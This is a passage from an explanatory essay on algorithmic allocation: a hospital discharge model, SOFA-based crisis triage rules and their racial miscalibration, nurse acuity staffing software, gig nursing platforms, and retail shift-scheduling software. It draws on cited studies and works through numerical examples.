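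The hospital responded with a local checklist for building and using models. Chin adds that the data scientists became advocates for formal fairness checks. Neither account says whether the hospital dropped the postcode or later used the model.

Chicago's plan to send case managers to the patients least likely to have trouble leaving may also have been inefficient. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a case manager has time for ten patients. Helping ten who are about to leave anyway might save a fifth of a day each, or two bed-days in total. Helping ten who are stuck in hospital because they have no carer or no safe home to go to might save a day each, or ten bed-days, although a case manager may be unable to solve these harder problems. The model predicted how long patients would stay, but the hospital needed to know how much a case manager would shorten each stay. MetroHealth, by contrast,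 directed its reminder calls to the patients most likely to have trouble attending.

Removing the postcode would not fully solve the problem, because other inputs can act as proxies, as in no-show models. A patient whose stay is long because of poverty would also get no more help than a clinically similar patient who is not poor.

Chin and his co-authors suggest *equal allocation*, giving each group a proportionate share of the help and using different cut-offs if necessary. If a hospital had 20 places with a case manager and two equally large groups of patients, one from richer and one from poorer neighbourhoods, a single cut-off might give 15 places to the richer group and 5 to the poorer. Separate cut-offs could give each group 10. Within each group, however, the places would still go to the patients expected to leave soonest. To reach those who have the most difficulty getting home, the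 hospital would have to change what the model predicts.

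## Ranking patients for intensive-care beds in a shortage

In a severe shortage of intensive-care beds or ventilators, a patient who doesn't get one may die. When COVID-19 threatened to cause such shortages in early 2020, US states and hospitals wrote or revised *crisis standards of care*, which are rules for rationing treatment in a disaster. Most of these rules use a score to rank patients and give priority to those most likely to survive.

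The rules resemble the optimizers in the earlier cases, and their objective is the number of survivors. A committee can apply them on paper, but some hospitals automated the scoring. *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* (Gershengorn, Holt and colleagues, 2021) describes two Miami hospitals that rehearsed their rule on real patients. At one, the health records system calculated the main part of the score.

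### How the score works

The main part of the priority score is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). It rates six systems (lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood and brain) from 0 to 4 by how badly each is failing, for a total of 0 to 24. Patients with higher totals are sicker and get lower priority. Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues (2025) point out in *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* that doctors designed SOFA to monitor patients with sepsis, not to predict who would survive.

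The rules group the totals into bands, and the cut-offs differ between rules. The table combines three widely copied systems described in *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) with the Massachusetts system from *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization* (Riviello, Dechen and colleagues, 2022).

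| Band | Pennsylvania | New York | Maryland | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first to get a bed) | 0–5 | 0–7 | 0–8 | 0–5 |
| 2 | 6–8 | 8–11 | 9–11 | 6–9 |
| 3 | 9–11 | 12 or more | 12–14 | 10–12 |
| 4 | 12 or more | none | 15 or more | 13 or more |

New York ranks patients by SOFA band alone. Massachusetts counts the band as 1 to 4 points, then adds 2 points if the patient will probably die of an existing condition within five years, or 4 if within one year. Patients with totals of 1 or 2 come first, those with 3 to 5 next, and those with 6 to 8 last. A patient with a SOFA score of 7 who will probably die of an existing condition within a year gets 2 + 4 = 6 points and goes into the last group.

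The kidney component depends on creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. A high level adds the same points whether the kidneys failed this week or have worked badly for years. Suppose two patients with pneumonia each have 4 points for their lungs and circulation, and one has 2 more for chronic kidney disease, for a total of 6. In Pennsylvania the patient with kidney disease drops to the second band, while in New York and Maryland both patients stay in the first. The Miami rule also adds 2 points for end-stage kidney disease, so it can penalize a patient twice for the same condition.

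In Miller and colleagues' data, 20% of Black patients had a history of kidney disease, compared with 12% of white patients. Black patients also have higher average creatinine levels than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Both differences raise Black patients' scores.

### Whether equal scores mean equal chances

Miller and colleagues compared SOFA organ-failure scores with deaths among Black and white patients, using 111,885 intensive-care stays at 118 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. The median score was 4 for both groups, but Black patients tended to have more points for the kidneys and fewer for the lungs and circulation. The kidney score overstated Black patients' risk, since their odds of dying were 9% lower than those of white patients with the same score. The blood score understated it, with odds 9% higher. In the highest-priority band under Pennsylvania's system, 2.7%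 of Black patients and 3.8% of white patients died.

To estimate how many Black patients the rules would wrongly give lower priority, the researchers raised the cut-offs for Black patients by 2 points, the increase needed for those who qualified for a bed to die at the same average rate as white patients who qualified. By that measure, Pennsylvania's rule would wrongly exclude 15.6% of all Black patients if there were beds only for the top band, and 2.3% in a mild shortage where only the bottom band missed out.

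The 2-point correction is probably too large. In Pennsylvania it would let in Black patients with scores of 6 and 7, of whom 9.4% died. White patients with the same scores would stay out, although only slightly more of them died (11.1%). Among white patients with a score of 8, 16.6% died, so the 1.7-percentage-point gap between Black and white patients with scores of 6 and 7 corresponds to about half a SOFA point. These are raw rates, and Miller and colleagues found a somewhat wider gap in the top band when they compared patients within the same hospital. Even so, a rule meant only to save the most lives would need a correction smaller than 2 points.

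Other large studies found that SOFA overestimates Black patients' risk. In *Equitably allocating resources during crises* (2021), Ashana and colleagues studied patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals and estimated that SOFA bands would wrongly deny top priority to 9.4% of all Black patients. *The Impact of Black Race on Pneumonia Severity Scoring Systems* cites a study of 166,751 intensive-care patients in which SOFA and two other scores predicted more deaths among Black and Hispanic patients than occurred.

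Part of the error may arise because SOFA does not account for age. Black patients in Miller and colleagues' data were on average almost eight years younger than white patients. Hermsen and colleagues examined 7,660 patients on life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals during the pandemic and found that being ten years older raised the risk of death as much as 2.6 additional SOFA points did. In the St. Louis hospitals where they tested their models, SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but only 5% did. Among patients over 80, it predicted that 14% would die, but 31% did.

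Adding age to the prediction only slightly reduced its overestimate of deaths among Black patients. The predicted death rate fell from 13.6% to 13.4%, while the actual rate was 12.0%. When Miller and colleagues adjusted for age, chronic illness and diagnosis, the racial difference also shrank but did not disappear.

SOFA was also weak at ranking these patients, with an AUC of 0.54 in St. Louis. New York's three bands had an AUC of 0.51, barely better than chance. A score that separates the mildly ill from the dying may be much less useful among people who all need life support.

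### The lowest priority group in Boston and Miami

Riviello and colleagues studied which patients would have come last under the Massachusetts rule. In April and May 2020, nurses at six Boston-area hospitals scored intensive-care patients in case the hospitals ran out of beds. Of the 79 Black patients with complete scores, 12 (15.2%) were in the lowest priority group, compared with 34 of the 419 other patients (8.1%). The difference was just statistically significant (p = 0.046) and would not have been if one fewer Black patient had been in that group.

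Gershengorn and colleagues found no such gap among 1,127 patients in Miami between May and July 2020. Based on each patient's worst score, 7.7% of both Black and white patients fell into the lowest group. After adjustment for age, insurance, neighbourhood income and other factors, Black and white patients' average scores were the same, with a margin of error of about 12%. The points for chronic illness moved 16% of both Black and white patients to a lower priority. They suggest that the rule may have reduced racial differences because it counted only a patient's most serious condition and grouped SOFA scores into broad bands.

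The Miami result conflicts with Miller and colleagues' less than it seems to, because they also found almost equal shares of Black and white patients in Pennsylvania's lowest band (4.0% and 3.9%). They argue that equal shares can be unfair if Black patients are more likely to survive than white patients with the same score. Gershengorn and colleagues did not compare survival by race, so their study can't test this. They also included COVID-19 patients on ordinary wards, many of whom would not have needed a ventilator.

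Boston's Black patients may have scored worse because they were sicker. Of these patients, 72% had COVID-19, compared with 32% of white patients. Among patients with COVID-19, priority did not differ significantly by race. The full score, which included long-term prospects, had an AUC of 0.79 and showed no clear miscalibration by race, although 79 patients are too few to rule out miscalibration. If the score was accurate, correcting the kidney component would not remove the gap. Riviello and colleagues argue that a rule can perpetuate the effects of racism even when it accurately gives low priority to people whom racism has made ill.

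Results also depend on which patients a hospital treats. *The potential impact of triage protocols on racial disparities in clinical outcomes* found that among COVID-19 patients in Yale's hospital system, Black patients had higher SOFA scores but not significantly higher mortality, which fits Miller and colleagues' account. But in Rochester, New York, white patients had slightly higher scores when they went onto ventilators. In *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care through simulation*, Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024) suspect that socially disadvantaged Black and Hispanic patients there may have been more likely to go to the area's other large hospital system.

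### What the public debate missed

Massachusetts published its rule for ranking intensive-care patients on April 7, 2020, whereas patients double-booked by a clinic's software usually can't see what it is programmed to optimize. The rule gave patients points for listed conditions, and advocates objected that Black and disabled people have more chronic illnesses. On April 20, the state issued a revision that instead based these points on a doctor's estimate of how long each patient would live.

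The rule kept SOFA, including its kidney component. Some doctors raised concerns about creatinine later in 2020, but the large studies that measured the problem appeared only in 2021. The published rule showed that creatinine counted, but finding out that it skewed estimates of Black patients' chances of survival required comparing scores with deaths by race.

The change Massachusetts did make, replacing a list of chronic illnesses with a doctor's judgement of life expectancy, shows no clear benefit in the Boston data. Under the old wording, 9% of Black patients and 8% of others got the maximum of 4 points, the worst rating, for chronic illness. Under the new wording, 20% of Black patients and 15% of others got 4 points for a short life expectancy. The gap between Black patients and others was not statistically significant under either version. The share of patients with the worst rating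 roughly doubled under the new wording, although the two versions covered different patients.

### Proposed corrections and their cost in lives

Herington and colleagues simulated several rules using 3,707 hospital stays in which patients needed a ventilator. They repeatedly drew patients in pairs, gave one ventilator to each pair, and assumed that the patient without it died. The table gives the lives saved per 1,000 patients in each group, compared with a lottery.

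| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 101.6 | 144.2 | 4.4 | 29.1 |
| Colorado 2020 (SOFA, chronic illness and age) | 86.0 | 109.2 | 7.7 | 26.3 |
| Exact SOFA score | 41.1 | 44.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| New York (SOFA bands) | 16.1 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 13.1 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and chronic illness) | 13.6 | 13.6 | 8.1 | 8.5 |

**Long-term survival.** The table gives some support to dropping points for chronic illness. Maryland's rule includes these points and New York's does not, yet Maryland's saved fewer lives and about as many life-years (423 and 409 per 1,000 patients). The two rules also use different SOFA bands, which may explain part of the difference. In the Rochester data, patients with higher chronic-illness scores were slightly *more* likely to survive, but this may not hold elsewhere.

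One argument for keeping the points for chronic illness is that a ventilator may give one patient another month and another patient 30 years. *Frailty Triage* discusses the objection that people whose poor health already reflects disadvantage become "doubly disadvantaged" when it also lowers their priority. The racial effect varies. In Miller and colleagues' data, the points would have lowered the priority of 9.6% of Black patients and 6.8% of white patients under Pennsylvania's rule, but in Miami the shares were equal.

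Ashana and colleagues found that leaving creatinine, a measure of kidney function, out of SOFA reduced the racial miscalibration. Colorado adopted a modified SOFA score in 2021 for this reason, but Herington and colleagues simulated the earlier version, so their results don't show how many more deaths the change would cause. Sudden kidney failure is a danger sign, and a score that ignores it loses some information. Comparing creatinine with the patient's usual level would keep that information, but triage staff may not know that level. Separate cut-offs by race, as in Miller and colleagues' calculation, would treat patients with the same score differently because of their race.

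A University of Pittsburgh rule takes one point off the priority score of patients from deprived areas, which moves them up one SOFA band. A patient from such an area with a SOFA score of 7, in the second band, then ties with a patient from elsewhere with a score of 4, in the first. In Miller and colleagues' data, about 12% of patients in the second band died, compared with about 4% in the first. If everyone refused a bed dies, the rule would lead to roughly one extra death for every 12 such ties in which the sicker patient gets the bed.

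The argument for accepting this drawback is that a deprived area may need more beds per resident because more of its people fall seriously ill. Miller and colleagues note that a rule can be fair between individual patients and still unfair between communities. They also describe reserve systems, which set aside some beds for people from disadvantaged areas and rank patients only within each category. In Boston, people from vulnerable areas did not have significantly worse priority scores, so an extra point would have given them an advantage instead of correcting an error in the score.

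In Riviello and colleagues' simulation of 244 patients on ventilators, a shortage of 140 ventilators caused 76 additional deaths under the Massachusetts score and 88 under a lottery, a difference that could be due to chance. A shortage of 30 caused 8 additional deaths under the score and 23 under the lottery. In the larger shortage, the additional deaths under the score amounted to 44% of Black patients and 29% of other patients, but a lottery did not consistently reduce deaths in any racial group.

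New York uses a lottery only to choose between patients in the same band. According to *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*, the state rejected first come, first served as the tiebreaker because poorer people may take longer to reach a hospital. Yet Gershengorn and colleagues cite research in which Black members of the public were more likely than white members to prefer first come, first served, and less likely to want to save the most life-years.

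**Age.** Putting younger patients first saved the most lives and life-years in Rochester, but it benefited Black and Hispanic patients far more than white patients, who were older. New York's rule was the most equal. Herington and colleagues call choosing it "levelling down", because it gives up large gains for Black and Hispanic patients in return for little benefit to white patients. But white patients made up three quarters of the stays, and across the whole data set, changing from New York's rule to youngest first would mean about 70 more Black and Hispanic survivors and 25 fewer white ones. This change is good if the aim is to save the most lives. Herington and colleagues describe the legal status of youngest-first rules as uncertain because they discriminate by age.

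### How often hospitals used the rules

Formal rationing of this kind was rare. Massachusetts hospitals added enough beds and ventilators to avoid it, and none of the 22 hospitals in Hermsen and colleagues' study activated its rationing rules. *How common SOFA and ventilator time trial criteria would have performed* mentions one documented case of ventilator rationing under New York's criteria, in New York City during the first wave. Alaska and Idaho later activated regional standards that permitted ventilator rationing, and Alaska's used New York's SOFA cut-offs. These activations do not show how many patients, if any, lost a ventilator because of a score.

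Nearly all the evidence on fairness therefore comes from simulations, and most of these cover only the first decision. Real rules also reassess patients and can take a ventilator away. *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* included this step, using data on patients from spring 2020, and found no apparent worsening of disparities by race or ethnicity. Its authors urge caution because most of their patients were white or non-Hispanic.

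Dropping a biased ranking rule would not by itself make care equal in a shortage, because overwhelmed hospitals can serve minority patients worse even if they never ration formally. *Hospital Strain During the COVID-19 Pandemic* analysed 5.9 million older patients with sepsis. When COVID-19 patients filled more than 40% of a hospital, rates of death and serious complications were 21% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and 45% higher for Hispanic patients.

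The rules have kept changing since the first wave. Hermsen and colleagues report that many states removed age after guidance from the civil rights office of the US health department. They want age restored because it predicts survival better than SOFA. Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (*Simulating crisis triage*, 2026) report that further guidance in 2022 led several states to revise their rules to comply with anti-discrimination law. They warn that points for chronic illness may still be open to legal challenge if the points aren't based on an individual prediction of survival to discharge. Pittsburgh's 2021 revision replaced SOFA and the list of chronic illnesses with estimates of each patient's risk of death.

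Walsh and colleagues built a simulation of eight ways of allocating ventilators, using data from 2,365 patients in New York City's first wave. It includes reassessment and Pittsburgh's point for deprived neighbourhoods, so it could help show how many more patients would die because of that point and whom it would help. They published the method in May 2026 and said they would publish the results separately.

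## Nurse staffing software and on-demand nursing platforms

Many hospitals use software to decide how many nurses each ward gets, and some fill gaps through apps that offer single shifts on demand. Both tools help a hospital avoid paying for nurses it doesn't need. When an estimate of how many nurses are needed is wrong, patients may go without care or a nurse may lose a day's pay.

### How software turns records into a number of nurses

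Hospitals call the amount of nursing a patient needs *acuity*. Staffing software estimates it from the electronic health record, using entries such as medications and transfusions, and gives each patient a workload score. Each score stands for a number of hours of care. The software adds up the hours for the ward and looks for the cheapest roster that supplies them:

minimize total wages, subject to: nurse-hours on the shift ≥ hours of care implied by the patients' scores

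As patients come and go, the required hours change, and managers call in extra nurses or send some home.

The required hours depend on what nurses have had time to record, but the formula takes them as given. Suppose a ward has 24 patients and nurses work 12-hour shifts. On a hectic day, the nurses put off updating records to look after patients, so 12 of the patients get a score one level too low.

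| Score | Hours of care per shift | Patients, by actual need | Patients, by late records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 8 | 14 |
| Medium | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| High | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Hours for the whole ward | | 72 | 60 |
| Nurses needed | | 6 | 5 |

The software therefore schedules five nurses for the next shift, although there is enough work for six. Those five have 60 hours between them to do 72 hours of work. If they also put off their record-keeping, the next count will be too low as well. A legal minimum number of nurses per patient would limit the damage, as would letting the charge nurse (the nurse who runs the shift) correct the scores.

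The records may also omit some kinds of work. National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, quotes Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in San Francisco. She says that nurses there teach patients about their condition throughout the stay, but that Epic's acuity system gives points for this teaching only when a patient is being discharged. This is a single nurse's account, and it covers only her hospital's settings.

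If it is typical, the omission matters most on wards where patients need more explanation. Suppose ten of the 24 patients speak little English and each needs an extra half hour per shift for interpreting. That adds five hours of work, or 7% of the ward's total, but the roster stays the same. A ward with many patients who are homeless or mentally ill could be left short of nurses in the same way.

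### What nurses and hospitals report about the scores

National Nurses United surveyed more than 2,300 registered nurses and members between January and March 2024. According to Advisory Board (2024), half said their employers used algorithms on health records to determine acuity. Of these, 69% said their own assessments differed from the computer's. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* reports that the nurses complained that the scores ignore patients' educational, psychosocial and emotional needs. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* adds that 29% could not override the software when they disagreed with it.

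The survey relies on self-reports from members of a union that campaigns against this software, and nurses with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. The 69% figure also doesn't show how large the disagreements were or how often the score was too low rather than too high.

UCLA Health's *Nurses’ feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* supports part of the complaint. When the hospital examined mismatches in its workload tool, it found that the causes included late or missing documentation and missing records of psychosocial care and care management. Other mismatches involved patients who had been admitted, transferred or discharged. The paper presents these findings as a step towards improving the tool.

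UCLA also describes benefits. Charge nurses use the scores to divide patients fairly among the nurses on a shift, and one of them, Mary Gay Dacquel, says the tool helps her do this more efficiently. The scores indicated that charge nurses were already good at evening out assignments. But scores that help divide the work can still understate the total. If every patient's score is 20% too low, the assignments will look balanced, but every nurse will have too much to do.

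Neither the union's survey nor UCLA's account independently measures the scores' accuracy. Nurses have an interest in higher scores, which bring more staff, and a hospital has an interest in lower ones. To settle who is right, observers would have to time the care that patients need on both busy and quiet shifts, then compare it with the scores and the nurses' estimates.

### Nurse staffing in hospitals that serve more Black patients

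Hospitals that treat many Black patients tend to have fewer nurses per patient, for reasons that would exist without staffing software. *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits* finds that these hospitals receive lower payments for patient care, and cites their lower nurse staffing. Insurance explains some of the revenue gap, since Black patients are more likely to be uninsured or on Medicaid, which generally pays hospitals less than private insurance or Medicare does.

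*Impact of sex, race, and social determinants of health on neonatal outcomes* reviews a study of infants with very low birth weight in newborn intensive care. In hospitals with many Black patients, 18.4% of the infants caught an infection and 63.4% went home without breast milk, compared with 14.3% and 43.0% in hospitals with few Black patients. Understaffing was more common in the hospitals with many Black patients. After the researchers adjusted for understaffing and nurses' working conditions, neither outcome differed significantly between the two groups of hospitals.

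This fits the idea that nursing accounts for much of the gap, but the adjustment doesn't separate staffing from working conditions or prove that either caused the harm. A later study in the same review found that nurses in the hospitals with more Black patients left about 50% more necessary care undone for lack of time.

Infants who were not Black also did worse in these hospitals. A hospital that compared its own Black and white infants could therefore find no difference even if both groups were getting less care than they would elsewhere. *Hospital Nurse Perspectives on Barriers and Facilitators*, a 2025 analysis of survey responses, provides further testimony that staffing is part of the problem. Nurses at both high- and low-performing hospitals overwhelmingly said that caring for socially disadvantaged patients requires safer staffing ratios.

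These studies do not examine staffing software, but such software could make an existing shortage harder to notice. If a hospital with too few nurses used its past staffing to decide how many hours each score stands for, the software would treat the shortage as normal. The records would also be incomplete more often, as on the ward in the example.

### How on-demand platforms set pay

On-demand platforms such as ShiftKey, Clipboard Health, CareRev and ShiftMed let nurses and nursing assistants use a phone app to book single shifts at hospitals and nursing homes. *Uber for Nursing* (Wells and Spilda, 2024), a report for the Roosevelt Institute, a US think tank, describes interviews with 15 nurses and 14 nursing assistants who had worked through these four companies. The interviews are good evidence of how the apps work and what can go wrong, but not of how often problems occur, because the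 29 workers are not a representative sample.

On ShiftKey and Clipboard, workers bid for a shift by naming an hourly rate, and the lowest bid wins. Someone who has to pay rent on Friday will usually accept less than someone with savings, so these auctions tend to give shifts to the workers who need money most urgently. Wells later told Proof News, in *Nurses Bid for Shifts on AI-Powered Gig Apps*, that she didn't know whether the facility or the platform sets the minimum bid.

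Ashley, a nursing assistant in rural Pennsylvania, averages $23 an hour on ShiftKey. She pays about $6 in fees per shift, mostly for a "safety fee" that covers things like background checks. Wells and Spilda put her take-home pay at roughly $13 an hour after costs. The fees come to about 75 cents an hour over an eight-hour shift, so most of the $10 difference must come from other things, such as taxes and the unpaid time she spends bidding.

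Hourly pay on the apps is often higher than in ordinary jobs. The nurses in the study averaged $59 an hour, compared with $45.42 for employed nurses nationally, and the nursing assistants averaged $22, compared with $18.33. However, most platforms treat workers as independent contractors, who get no paid sick leave or unemployment insurance and must buy their own uniforms and equipment. Nursing assistants have less extra pay to cover these costs, and more than half of them in the United States are Black or from other minorities, whereas 80% of registered nurses are white.

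Some platforms set pay rates by algorithm. AI Now Institute's *Uber for Nursing* (2026), a follow-up that Wells co-wrote, quotes a manager at Mercy, a hospital system in the Midwest, as saying the software offers the most money where the need is greatest. Another administrator said that without such a tool the hospital would probably have raised pay for everyone who picked up a shift. Paying more for the shifts that are hardest to fill helps patients on short-staffed wards, but by the second administrator's account, some of the hospital's savings come from paying other nurses less than they would otherwise have earned.

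Both reports also warn that platforms could use personal data, including debts, to work out the lowest rate a particular nurse would accept. Neither documents a nursing platform doing this. Workers report that two nurses can get different rates for the same work at the same hospital, but bidding alone would produce such differences.

### Who bears the risk of a cancelled shift

Dana, a nurse in St. Louis, has to arrange childcare before a CareRev shift without knowing whether the hospital will cancel it. She gets nothing if the hospital cancels more than two hours before the start, and sometimes gets two to four hours' pay if it cancels later. Terms vary by company and by shift, but almost all the workers interviewed complained about unpaid cancellations or shortened shifts.

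At the study's average rate, a nurse earns $708 for a 12-hour shift and loses all of it if the hospital cancels at three hours' notice. If hospitals cancelled 23% of a nurse's shifts without pay, the nurse's average pay across all booked hours, including the cancelled ones, would fall to the $45.42 an hour that employed nurses earn. Assistants' average pay would fall to that of employed assistants if hospitals cancelled about 17% of their shifts. Neither percentage accounts for the contractors' extra costs.

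If the hospital can also cancel for free, it has a reason to book more nurses than it expects to need and cancel the extra ones on the morning of the shift. Clinics have a similar reason to overbook patients.

Platforms also penalize workers who cancel or miss shifts. ShiftMed scores workers' reliability based on how many shifts they complete and how early they cancel. Workers with high scores get earlier access to shifts, and those with low scores can be suspended. On Clipboard, a nurse who misses a shift loses 85 of 100 attendance points and has to earn them back over weeks or months. The Markup's *What Happens When Nurses Are Hired Like Ubers* (2023) describes Shawnika Howell, a California nurse who missed the app's request to confirm her attendance because she was driving to the shift. When she arrived, Clipboard had given the shift to someone else, and she was left with 15 points.

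Such penalties have a purpose, because a nursing home can't safely leave 30 residents without an assistant. But they can also lead staff to work while sick. Kristin, a nursing assistant near Portland, Oregon, told Wells and Spilda that she worked a Clipboard shift with COVID-19 because she couldn't find a way to cancel without losing points. A care worker in Ohio told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that Clipboard froze her account for infractions that included cancelling because of illness.

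Federal inspection reports obtained by The Markup provide some evidence, beyond workers' own accounts, that patients can suffer. In one case, a ShiftKey aide at a nursing centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, left a resident alone on the toilet, and the resident fell and broke a leg. The aide said the centre's staff had never told her to stay. At a Louisiana facility, inspectors counted 126 agency shifts in eight days and found that nobody had verified the training of any of the workers. Inspectors faulted the facilities in both cases, but the reports do not show whether such failures are more common with app workers than with permanent staff.

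Despite these complaints, 19 of the 29 interviewed workers planned to stay with the apps, mainly because they could fit shifts around caring for their families. People who had left in frustration were probably harder to find for interviews. In a 2024 survey by the Massachusetts Nurses Association, 59% of more than 500 nurses said they would not be interested in finding contract work through such an app.

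### How the platforms respond

ShiftKey's general counsel, Regan Parker, told The Markup that the company connects facilities with professionals who have chosen to be independent and who set their own schedules and pay rates. ShiftKey didn't answer questions about the inspection reports. Clipboard's spokesperson, Sarah Bauer, said that workers affirm that they are contractors and agree to the attendance policy, and that the company encourages them to report safety concerns. When Illinois regulators asked about wage complaints, Clipboard's lawyers replied that the company was an online marketplace, not a staffing agency.

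AI Now's report drew less of a response. Clipboard and ShiftKey did not immediately reply when Bove (2026) asked for comment for *The tech industry is applying an Uber-style ‘gigification’ model to nursing*, and none of the app companies answered Proof News.

Parker's argument has some merit, since workers do choose their shifts and many value that. But a company can offer flexible shifts without making its workers contractors. ShiftMed also lets workers choose their shifts and treats them as employees, although some of its workers complained about conditions too.

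### Laws, court rulings and union contracts

The AI Now Institute reports that lawmakers in at least 17 US states have introduced bills since 2022 that would treat on-demand nursing platforms as a new kind of business. Colorado's 2022 law exempts them from all of its rules for healthcare staffing agencies. A Georgia bill to exempt them from unemployment insurance and workers' compensation was still pending in April 2026, according to the institute's *Uber For Nursing Part II Appendix A Table of State Policies* (2026).

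A similar Wisconsin bill failed in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *AB 794*. Under its companion bill, a platform could treat workers as contractors only if, among other conditions, it did not penalize them for accepting or rejecting shifts (BillTrack50, *Senate Bill 768*). That condition may not have ruled out a points system like Clipboard's, which penalizes workers for missing shifts they have already accepted.

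New York, by contrast, placed the platforms under its staffing-agency rules in 2025. The platforms must register every year and report wages by type of job every quarter. Clipboard, Nursa and Kare, which had all been in contact with the state's policymakers, were not operating there after the law passed. The reports should show what nurses earn on average, but they don't change who pays for a cancelled shift. Several US cities regulate who pays for cancelled shifts in shops and restaurants.

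Courts have limited the contractor model in individual cases. Bove reports that in 2025 an appeals court upheld a $9.3 million ruling against Steadfast Medical Staffing, a company that matches nurses with facilities, for knowingly misclassifying about 1,100 workers as contractors.

Unions have begun to negotiate limits on hospital software. Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, returned to work in February 2026 after a 41-day strike with a contract that covers AI. The hospital may not require them to use AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions, and it must meet with the union if AI reduces staffing or undermines care. The clause could apply to a workload score, but its first test has been over outsourced jobs. The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026) reports that Montefiore moved 12 nursing jobs that involved checking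 insurance paperwork to a contractor, Datavant, and that executives say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses. The union will struggle to enforce the clause if nobody at the hospital knows whether a supplier's tool uses AI.

Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI protections in a new contract that autumn, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026).

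### Rosters built around staff preferences

Scheduling software can also take account of when staff want to work. *ШІ розв'язує одну проблем охорони здоров’я Британії* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of a CNBC report, describes Patchwork Health, a London company that builds rosters from clinicians' working patterns and preferences as well as the hospital's needs. Its co-founder estimates that this could save a hospital about £250,000 a year per specialty on temporary staff. The reasoning is plausible, because a roster that ignores part-time staff's availability leaves some days overstaffed and others short, and the hospital then has to hire temporary workers.

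Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool, developed a similar tool in 2026 with the Hartree Centre, a public computing research centre. It generates rosters from staff's leave, working patterns and qualifications, and is meant to make them fairer and more predictable. Its success will depend partly on how it handles conflicting requests. If six nurses ask for Christmas off and the ward can spare two, a program that grants as many requests as possible could give the time off to the same two every year.

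## Shift scheduling in shops and restaurants

Shops and restaurants also use software to match staffing to hourly changes in demand. Retailers are under strong pressure to keep hours down. *Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) cites an estimate that labour makes up 85% of the costs a store can control. The study describes how the clothing chain Gap builds its schedules, and it tests what happens when store managers make them steadier.

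### From a sales forecast to a shift

The process starts at head office, where the finance department forecasts a store's sales or footfall by adjusting the figure from the same week of the previous year for factors such as business trends and the weather. A second formula converts the expected sales into hours of work. Gap records sales and footfall every 15 minutes, which is often enough for a retailer to track the busy and quiet parts of a day closely.

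The software then gives the hours to people. Full-time staff come first, and part-timers share what is left according to the times they have said they are available. A simplified version of the problem is:

minimize the total, over all intervals, of |staff scheduled − staff needed|, subject to: total hours = the store's labour budget, and every shift falls within the worker's stated availability

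This formula gives two rosters the same score if they fit the forecast equally well, even if one of them moves everybody's shifts from the week before. Stating their availability protects workers only in part, because they can rule out certain hours but can't choose the hours they get. Part-timers usually offer more hours than the store has, so the software spreads the hours thinly over many people. Only 5% of the hourly staff in the Gap study worked full-time.

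### Who pays when the forecast is wrong

Gap's stores took in an average of $125 per hour of staff time. Suppose a shop with the same ratio expects $3,000 in sales on Saturday afternoon, so it schedules 24 hours of work, or six four-hour shifts. But it rains, sales reach only $2,000, and the shop needs only four of those shifts. The table shows who pays for the two extra shifts, assuming a wage of $15 an hour.

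| Arrangement for the last two shifts | Cost to the shop | Pay lost by the two workers |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shifts | $120 | $0 |
| On-call shifts, cancelled without pay | $0 | $120 |
| On-call shifts, cancelled with half pay | $60 | $60 |

A worker with an *on-call shift* must keep the time free and learns only a few hours ahead whether the shop needs them. On-call shifts move the $120 cost of the forecasting error from the shop to two of its lowest-paid staff, who may also have paid for childcare they didn't need. The forecast is no more accurate. Sending people home early also moves the cost to staff, but on a smaller scale.

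Short notice burdens workers less directly. A forecast made three days ahead is usually better than one made two weeks ahead, so a shop that posts its roster late wastes fewer staff hours. But its workers can't arrange childcare, classes or a second job until the roster appears.

The employer is usually better placed to bear this risk. In a chain with hundreds of shops, some will be busier than expected on any given day and others quieter, so the errors partly cancel out. A person working 15 hours a week has no such way to offset a lost shift. In Gap's ordinary stores, the standard deviation of weekly scheduled hours was nearly 7, so a typical bad week could cost such a worker almost half their usual pay.

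### The software and the targets behind it

The software is not solely to blame for these problems, because it works to a budget that people set. Gap's store managers described a weekly panic about staying within their allotted hours. When a store went over, an email to the whole district showed its name in red. That pressure would give managers a reason to cut shifts even with a paper roster.

Week-to-week changes in footfall accounted for only 30% of the variation in Gap's weekly payroll hours. Some of the rest may be forecasting error, because the software bases staffing on predicted footfall. But store managers also blamed decisions at headquarters. One expected a delivery of 250 boxes and got 11. Marketing changed promotions after managers had posted the roster, which required new signs and price tags. Another manager had four days' notice of a visit by senior executives and added 100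 to 150 hours of work to prepare for it. These accounts come from interviews, and store managers might be inclined to blame headquarters, but earlier research on other retailers found similar complaints.

The software made it harder to keep schedules stable. Managers couldn't easily copy one week's roster into the next, and the program didn't account for workers' skills. Many managers therefore rewrote its schedules by hand. At another retailer that Williams and colleagues cite, managers edited 70% of software-generated schedules.

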